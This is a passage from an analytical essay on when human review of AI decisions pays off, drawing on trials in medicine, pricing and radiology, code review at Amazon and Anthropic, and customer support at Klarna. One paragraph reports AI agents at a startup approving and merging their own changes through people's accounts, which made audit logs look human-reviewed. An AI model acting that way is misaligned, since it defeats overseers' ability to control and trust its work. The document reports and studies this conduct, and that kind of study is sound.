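Recent medical research mostly fits that expectation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials with physicians. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they received its opinion before or after giving their own, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital paying for the physician's time would have gained no measurable accuracy over using the AI alone.

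*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares answers to 150 primary care cases. It reports a poor or very poor verdict for 20.7% of the physicians' answers, compared with 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus and 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT. No physician reviewed a model's answers, so the comparison doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a model's errors. It does suggest that physicians who review AI answers in primary care are now often less accurate than the models they check.

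In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for AI errors that people could catch. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini answered questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. On the questions used to test ways of combining human and model answers, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. On only 8.9% of questions were people right and the model wrong. Since the model got 31.1% wrong, even a perfect method for deciding when to trust people would have caught at most 29% of its errors.

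The methods that Xu and colleagues tested caught almost none of the model's errors. Choosing between the human and AI answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct answers. The participants were not specialists, and some questions required postgraduate science. A claims assessor who reviews familiar claims should do better, but nothing in the study supports assuming that a human reviewer will catch a large share of errors by default.

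Replacing human reviewers with an AI reviewer does not eliminate wrongful overrides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzes 4,551 judgments by language models checking whether work complied with rules. When given long records of how the work was done, some models confidently rejected more correct work, though the models did not miss more errors.

### Catch rates and override rates that justify review

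The decision rule shows how good a reviewer has to be. If a wrongful override costs the company as much as an uncaught error (M = L), and review costs nothing, the rule reduces to

f < c · e / (1 − e)

When the error rate e is low, the wrongful override rate f has to be much smaller than the catch rate c, because correct decisions greatly outnumber wrong ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the reported counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

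We can treat each physician's final answer as a review of CORA's. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, and the physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 of those, a wrongful override rate of 10.4%. The reviews removed 31 errors and added 67. If each error costs a clinic $1,000, review costs it an average of about $49 per case, before the physician's pay. Even free review would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error cost more than twice as much as a wrongful override.

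For the refund company, the highest acceptable rate of wrongful overrides depends mostly on which decisions people review:

| Decisions reviewed | Error rate | Highest f if reviewers catch 34% and review is free | Highest f if they catch 60% and review is free | Highest f if they catch 60% and a review costs $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged tenth | 14% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| All decisions | 2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | Review never pays |
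| All decisions, better software | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.12% | Review never pays |

The physicians' 10.4% exceeds every figure in the table. Their rates may not carry over to refunds, which are simpler and often easy to check against a record. But if the software errs in 0.2% of decisions, a reviewer who catches 60% of those errors does net harm by wrongly overturning two correct decisions in a thousand. As software improves, reviewing every decision becomes harmful unless reviewers almost never overrule the software by mistake.

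Two experiments discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues show how the value of human review depends on the reviewer's own skill. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is four more errors per hundred decisions than the AI made alone, so a company would do better without the reviewers even if they worked for free. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is 17 fewer errors per hundred than the AI made alone. If each error cost $40, their review would be worth paying for at any price below $6.80 a decision.

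### Managers who overrule prices

Laboratory participants have little at stake, and a company's own staff may have information that its software lacks. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace it with a larger one. The researchers secretly blocked some of these overrides, so managers could not change their behavior in response.

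The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. For safety, it included only the half of the overrides that Zalando forecast would do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because these products appear to have earned very little when managers set their prices. The managers' prices probably did poorly partly because managers had to choose the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could vary it.

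A second experiment, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked all overrides for 13 days. Where managers had tried to intervene, revenue fell by 38%, but the change in profit was not statistically significant. The effect on profit again differed between two kinds of override. Blocking the half of overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

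Zalando would therefore have gained little by removing its managers, and more by letting software review their overrides and reject the ones likely to lose money. Such a filter lowers f in the decision rule while keeping many of the useful corrections. It was cheap to build because Zalando already forecast the profit margin at each price, whereas an insurer has no comparable forecast of whether a patient needs a test.

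An override that costs the company money may still benefit its customers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 people play competing sellers. Some could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high as long as its competitor did the same. As in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, more people adopted the algorithm when they could override it. By the last game, prices were lower in markets where sellers had access to the algorithm than in markets where they did not, partly because people kept undercutting its prices.

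### Radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on something close to their normal work, reading chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

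The radiologists responded to the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the AI had used the same X-rays they were reading. As a result, the predictions improved their readings when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy and worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists also took about 4% longer to read X-rays with the predictions than without.

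Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Missing a serious lung disease surely does more than $100 of harm, but a company that bears only a small part of that harm could still find it profitable to automate almost every case.

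That experiment used an image classifier published in 2019, so the exact shares are out of date. The method is still useful because it divides cases between people and software instead of assigning both to every case.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a partial reduction in human review. Swedish screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

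*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, the ones most likely to have been missed, occurred in 1.55 women per thousand with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and that many Swedish regions have started using it.

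This trial is the best evidence that an organization can cut human review and get better decisions. It supports removing the second reader from most scans. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show what would have happened if the AI had cleared low-risk scans alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

### Rare errors and information the software lacks

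Average accuracy counts every error equally, which can make reviewers look less valuable than they are. Suppose the refund company's reviewers check every decision and still catch 60% of errors, but wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions, twice the rate in the earlier example. The company then loses $90,400 a month.

Now suppose that two decisions a month would each pay out $60,000 by mistake, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. Full review becomes worthwhile if reviewers catch more than about three quarters of these large errors. An experiment with 736 decisions, like the one with CORA, would have a 1.5% chance of including at least one of these errors.

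Defenders of full review would still need to show that people catch large errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants tended to miss them, though a $60,000 refund for a pair of shoes is easier to recognize as a mistake than a bad forecast of a test score. The company could also send only refunds above a certain amount to a person, which is cheaper than reviewing them all. Rare disasters justify universal review only if no one can anticipate them well enough to write such a rule.

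Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the software lacks. In the X-ray experiment, the AI had only the image, while access to the patient's clinical history brought radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Walter cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff, who also had the caller's own account, overruled many of them. Reviewers keep this advantage only until the company gives the software the same information. That may be easy with an order history but difficult with a phone call or a confidential medical record.

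### Review designs that help

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so, but their final answers were still less accurate than those of the AI, CORA. In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Always choosing the right one would have raised accuracy to 94%, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. The physicians were poor at choosing between the two answers, especially when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer. In those cases, they kept their own correct answer only 8 out of 23 times, compared with 23 out of 25 when they saw no support.

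Results were better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people also made separate judgments, guessing the answer to a question before they saw their AI teammates' answers. People alone were right a little more than a third of the time. The teams were right 81.7% of the time, compared with roughly three quarters for the best AI on each team, even if that AI was chosen with hindsight for each question. This is an exception to the pattern that weaker human partners reduce a stronger AI's performance. People mostly contributed by choosing well among the AI answers, since only 7.7% of final answers differed from all of them.

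The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different errors. Combining judgments this way requires a person to do the whole task before their answer is compared with the AI's, so each review costs as much as a human decision, which is affordable for a doubtful cancer scan but not for a $40 refund.

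A cheaper design hides the software's verdict and shows the reviewer only the evidence it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking, using claims the AI was unsure about. The evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and they did no worse than without help when it was wrong. Assistance that revealed the verdict helped more when the verdict was right but did more harm when it was wrong.

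The way companies pay reviewers can also make them defer too much. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational reviewer accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the reviewer are right, λ is the effort of working out an answer, γ is the reward for a correct decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, earns 6 cents for a correct decision and loses nothing for a wrong one. If avoiding the effort is worth 2 cents to them, they will accept any AI answer with at least a 57% chance of being right. This is sensible given their pay, and training will not change that.

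Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this with bonuses in an experiment where 180 people classified distorted images. One group earned a bonus for every image they classified correctly without accepting the AI's answer. Some pursued the bonus even when doing so made them less accurate. Another group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI and made better decisions overall, although the maximum pay was the same for everyone. The design depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong, and in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to that.

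## Software: what unreviewed changes cost and who pays

Companies that write software for their own use get fast feedback on their errors and bear much of the cost. A retailer learns within minutes that its checkout has stopped working, and it loses the sales itself, whereas a shopper may never learn that a refused refund was a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that losing money makes companies restore human oversight, which should happen in software of this kind if they are right. If competition leads companies to remove reviewers even here, the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues becomes more plausible for markets where errors are harder to see.

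### How a code change reaches customers

Programmers normally edit a copy of the software that customers are using, then propose their changes as a pull request. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads the changed lines, asks for any corrections and approves it. The programmer then merges the change into the shared code. Deployment copies the new version to the company's servers, often for a small share of customers first. If something breaks, the company can revert the change, which means restoring the old version.

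A colleague who reviews code is a human in the loop, so every change waits for them. Gradual release and quick reverts lower L, the private cost of an uncaught error, because a fault that reaches 1% of customers for ten minutes does little damage. A company that can revert changes quickly therefore has less reason to pay for review.

### Amazon's outages and the 90-day reset

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as a contributor. On March 5, the site failed for six hours after someone released a change without going through Amazon's formal documentation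 and approval process. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. For each change, engineers had to document it in an internal approval tool, get two people to review it, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and said it was temporary. Amazon would meanwhile invest in more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

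How much AI contributed to the outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the second omitted the phrase. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

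Amazon also denied adding any approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times had reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon called this untrue, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the senior reviews as fact. Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset, because the reported two-person rule applied to all changes on the listed systems, whether or not AI had helped. No one has reported that AI played a role in the March 5 outage, so a rule limited to AI-assisted work might not have stopped it.

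In a smaller case a few months earlier, in December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region. The Financial Times attributed the outage to AI, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon lost sales through its own errors and added human review within days, although no regulator had ordered it to. The self-driving evidence contained no such case. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but Amazon already had an approval process on March 5. It failed because someone could skip it, so the company needed enforcement at least as much as it needed more reviewers.

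A rough calculation shows why two reviewers could be worth paying for. Suppose each lost order cost Amazon $3 in profit, after allowing for shoppers who came back later. The March 5 outage then cost about $19 million. If engineers cost $100 an hour and each reviewer spends half an hour on a change, that sum would pay to review 189,000 changes, or about six a day on each of the 335 systems for 90 days. The prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of delay, but it suggests that preventing one such outage could pay for the whole reset, while applying the same rule to a minor internal tool would waste money. Amazon did not bear the whole loss, since independent merchants make more than half of the sales on its site.

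The 90 days would have ended in June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results or said whether the two-person rule continued. It has kept promoting AI coding. In August its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI after 25 years without programming (Galetti, 2026, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*). In October the company revised its guideline for software engineers to stress that outcomes matter more than which tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from how much AI engineers use to results for customers. The change removes one reason to use AI carelessly, but it does not require human review.

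### Knight Capital's missing second check

A much older case shows how large L can be. In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, one of the biggest traders of American shares, updated the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that no second technician had checked the work and that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

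The new code reused an old switch. On the eighth server, that switch still activated a disused trading function that kept buying and selling after an order was complete. When the market opened on August 1, the server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

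Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. It needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year. If checking the eight servers had cost $100, it would have been worth doing even to prevent a one-in-four-million chance of this loss.

Nearly all of the loss fell on Knight and its shareholders, so the company had a strong financial reason to check, yet it had no rule requiring anyone to do so. A company has to imagine an error before it can estimate L, and Knight had not imagined this one. The market's punishment came too late to correct Knight, though its competitors may have learned from it. The SEC's $12 million fine was small compared with the trading loss.

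### More incidents and more unreviewed changes

Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing engineering work, has the largest set of data on what happens inside companies. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI tools least with the two when they used them most.

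| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

Faros concludes that the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the same teams merged 16% more changes and had 58% more incidents, incidents per change would have risen by only about 36%. The figures probably come from different sets of teams, because not every company records every measure. The 58% rise in monthly incidents is a safer basis for estimating what companies lost.

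The comparison also cannot show that AI caused the rise. Other things changed over the two years, including layoffs, and Faros had not yet tested whether larger code changes explain most of the extra incidents. Size may explain a good deal, since *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analyzed 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and found that differences between agents in the number of quality problems largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change.

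The 31% increase in the share of changes that skip review is hard to interpret because Faros does not give the starting level. If the share was 10% before, it would now be about 13%. Faros counts review by an AI agent as review, so neither a human nor an AI agent reviewed these changes.

Faros recommends improving the code before anyone reviews it, rather than just adding reviewers. Adding reviewers is difficult. In Faros's data, the median pull request spends more than five times as long in review when AI use is high, partly because it waits for senior engineers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of delay to drive reviewers out, but many companies have tolerated it so far.

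*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. At 82% of respondents' organizations, developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% of respondents said they understand the purpose of the AI-generated code they review but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Much of this manual review may therefore be closer to nominal oversight than one would expect from the 82% figure.

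### Whether changes written by AI agents are worse

At most of the companies Faros studied, people wrote code with AI assistance, and agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own. Public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, provide more evidence about agents.

The evidence on whether AI agents write worse code than humans is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents with similar human ones. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate, but the results for other agents differed. The data end in July 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. In a December 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit, described in Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, automated tools flagged an average of 10.8 issues per pull request in 320 written with AI, compared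 with 6.5 in 150 written by humans. Some of these issues may be harmless, and CodeRabbit sells a product for finding them.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. Reverts count only errors that someone noticed and decided to undo. Code that nobody has changed for a year may be good, or nobody may be using it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of those changes were corrections. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that in studies of merged code generally, how researchers measure quality decides whether agent or human code looks better.

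Estimates of how often people review agents' code differ just as much. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent-written changes and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review. On those figures, agents hardly changed the amount of human review. But the paper notes that the review may be less independent, because the only person reviewing an agent's code is often the one who asked for it. That person counts as a separate reviewer only if the agent is considered the author rather than a tool.

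*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives a lower figure, with a person visibly taking part in the review of only about 30% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample. About 71% had some visible review, but AI agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those. The two papers study different projects, and neither can detect a maintainer who reads a change without leaving a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) has the same limitation. It found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made corrections in 79% of 364 merged agent changes, though some of those changes may not have needed any.

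Maintainers of public projects appear to be more careful with agents' changes than with colleagues'. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at five projects whose maintainers handled both. Among changes that nobody but the author had approved, 61% of those by humans were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of those by agents. Maintainers merged about 95% of approved changes from each group. Most of these agent changes came from one product, Devin, but the result suggests that skipping review is partly an old habit among trusted colleagues that projects have not fully extended to agents.

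A recorded approval may not mean that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) searched the logs of AI agents at a financial technology startup and found that agents had issued approval and merge commands themselves through people's accounts. An auditor who looked only at the list of approved changes would have seen a person's name beside each one. The logs could not show whether a person had decided on the approval first.

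### Users who approve everything

An AI coding agent also runs commands while it works, including ones that delete files or send data to another computer. Many agents ask for permission before each risky command, so the programmer is the human in the loop dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows as they use it more.

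Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one permission request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. An AI classifier that judges whether each command is safe blocked 89% of the same commands.

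The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting the programmer for every command. On these numbers, a company that already has the classifier should not also pay for human approval.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic tried to address this by examining real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users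 chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The experiment's results also do not include how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked by mistake.

Users paid more attention when the agent asked them about something larger, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Human oversight may therefore be more likely to last at the level of plans, where there are few decisions and the programmer knows what they want and the agent does not.

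In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The new default is also commercially attractive, because business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests, although keener users may have adopted it first.

### How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how the team checks that code.

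Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that has not seen the earlier work reviews the change. Then several agents search the pull request for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review checks for security problems, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier estimates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team releases it gradually so they can undo mistakes quickly.

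According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), the changes that always need a person's approval include those to billing, the program that updates customers' copies of the software, and the files that control the automated tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, which closes the gap found at the financial technology startup.

The team tries to minimize human time without increasing reverts or incidents. It wants most changes to need no more than one person, who can be the author. This is close to the decision rule in practice, because the team cuts reviews until errors start to rise. The method works only for errors that show up quickly. A security hole that nobody exploits for two years would not affect the revert rate while the team was deciding how much to review.

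From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts still rose by 20%. The figures come from a company that sells both the coding agent and AI code review, and they do not separate the effect of the new review process from that of better models. They are still strong evidence that a team can greatly reduce how much code people read without a visible rise in errors.

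All of the AI reviewers are versions of Claude, so they may share its blind spots, as Catalini and his coauthors warn. The programmer who writes as paddo tested this on personal projects by having a model from another company review changes after Claude had. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews. These numbers are rough because the 51 reviews included repeated rounds on the same changes, and one large change produced 12 of the 29. Programmers had also altered some of the code between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were correct, rejecting about a quarter. The results still suggest that money is often better spent on a second model than on another vote from the first.

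More machine review does not always improve code. Imbue, an AI company, had one agent write code, a second review it and a third make the corrections. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports that average scores did not change significantly, although the reviewer often raised legitimate issues. As the title indicates, the corrections sometimes damaged code that had been right, the machine equivalent of a wrongful override. One of the Claude Code team's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds.

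AI review also costs money, typically $15 to $25 per change for the version of Anthropic's reviewer sold to customers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early*. At $100 an hour, $20 buys 12 minutes of an engineer's time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% when it introduced the reviewer internally. Most human reviewers had apparently been approving changes with little comment, so the AI was replacing review that was less careful than the old process implied.

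Human review also taught colleagues how the system worked. The Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete understanding of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Accepting this saves time every day but could be expensive in an outage that Claude cannot diagnose. The Santander researchers said standard calculations leave out this loss of know-how.

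### More human review, machine review or none

Companies are doing all three, and the choice depends mainly on what a failure would cost them. Amazon added more human review for 335 critical systems. The Claude Code team kept human review for billing and updates and replaced most of the rest with automated review. CodeRabbit releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. However, its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose this freedom until their record improves.

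Machine review is growing fastest. In the Faros data, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI agents rose from zero to 25%, and 47% of respondents to the CodeRabbit survey said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. People are probably spending more total time on review as well. In a survey by the software company BairesDev, cited by Kerner, 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. But much of this increase comes from having more changes to review, and each change can still get less attention.

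### Why more incidents have not slowed adoption

AI coding has kept spreading despite the incidents. According to Anthropic, the proportion of GitHub projects where coding agents are at work is now over twice what it was in late 2025. Using AI is probably rational for most teams. Suppose a team of ten developers costs $150,000 a month and causes two incidents a month. If AI raises their output by 34%, as in the Faros data, the extra work would have cost about $51,000 without it. A 58% rise in incidents adds 1.16 incidents a month. The team therefore gains unless an incident costs more than about $44,000, not counting the price of the AI.

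Many incidents cost far less than that, because the company notices within minutes and reverts the change. A failed checkout at Amazon costs far more, which is why people still review changes there. But the estimate of the benefit may be too high. In the tenth of Faros's data that includes releases, teams deployed software 11% less often when AI use was high, so some of the extra work may not have reached customers.

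Many companies would not know if they had passed the break-even point. In the CodeRabbit survey, 30% of respondents said their organizations track how much AI they use, but only 22% said they track defects that reach live systems, and 24% said they track nothing about code review. A manager can see the extra output this week, while the cost of incidents is spread over support calls, lost customers and engineers' overtime. Competition may well push such companies to cut review too far, and it can take a long time for the losses to become obvious.

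Companies that sell software to others have a weaker incentive to review changes, because many of their errors stop someone else's business. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines, which canceled thousands of flights, estimated its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. After the crash, CrowdStrike responded mainly by testing more and releasing such updates in stages, so that a faulty one would reach fewer customers before someone stopped it.

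## Services: why some companies brought people back and others did not

A software team can undo a faulty change in minutes, but a company that has dismissed its support staff may need months to hire and train new ones. Its customers can usually go elsewhere in the meantime. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, service companies that automate too much should lose money and bring people back without waiting for a regulator. Several companies have publicly brought people back since 2025, but some of those people do work that the software did badly rather than oversee it.

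### Customer support

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024. Within a month the assistant was handling two thirds of customers' chats, which Klarna said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had resulted in "lower quality".

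The return to human agents was smaller than the admission suggests. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), it began with two people who logged in remotely, as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped such staff would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already used through contractors. It had therefore never stopped using human agents, and much of the planned hiring would replace one group of them with another. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left.

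Accounts of what went wrong differ. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch and later said that customers rated the assistant about as highly as human agents. Both accounts could be true. If 95% of questions are simple, such as password resets, a company can handle the other 5% badly with little effect on its average satisfaction score.

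By November 2025 Klarna estimated that its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. That is a 19% rise, but active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The company's staff has also kept shrinking, from about 5,500 employees to below 3,000 according to Computer Weekly. Klarna (2026) reports that its headcount fell by 49% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 while its revenue doubled. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can find a product and buy it for the user, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Klarna is letting software make more decisions while keeping people available for customers who ask for them.

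How much a customer is worth helps explain why some companies brought people back and others did not. Klarna earns about $30 a year in revenue from its average user. At the $40 an hour used in the earlier examples, a human conversation of seven and a half minutes costs $5. Even if all the revenue were profit, agents would cover their wages only if one in six of the customers they talked to stayed a year longer as a result. Users of Klarna's banking services bring in $107 a year, so for them it would be about one in 21. This difference fits Siemiatkowski's description of human service in June 2025 as a "VIP thing".

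Klarna's human agents provide oversight only on appeal. They can correct the assistant if a customer doubts its answer and asks for a person. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a late fee will pay the fee, and no agent will see the conversation.

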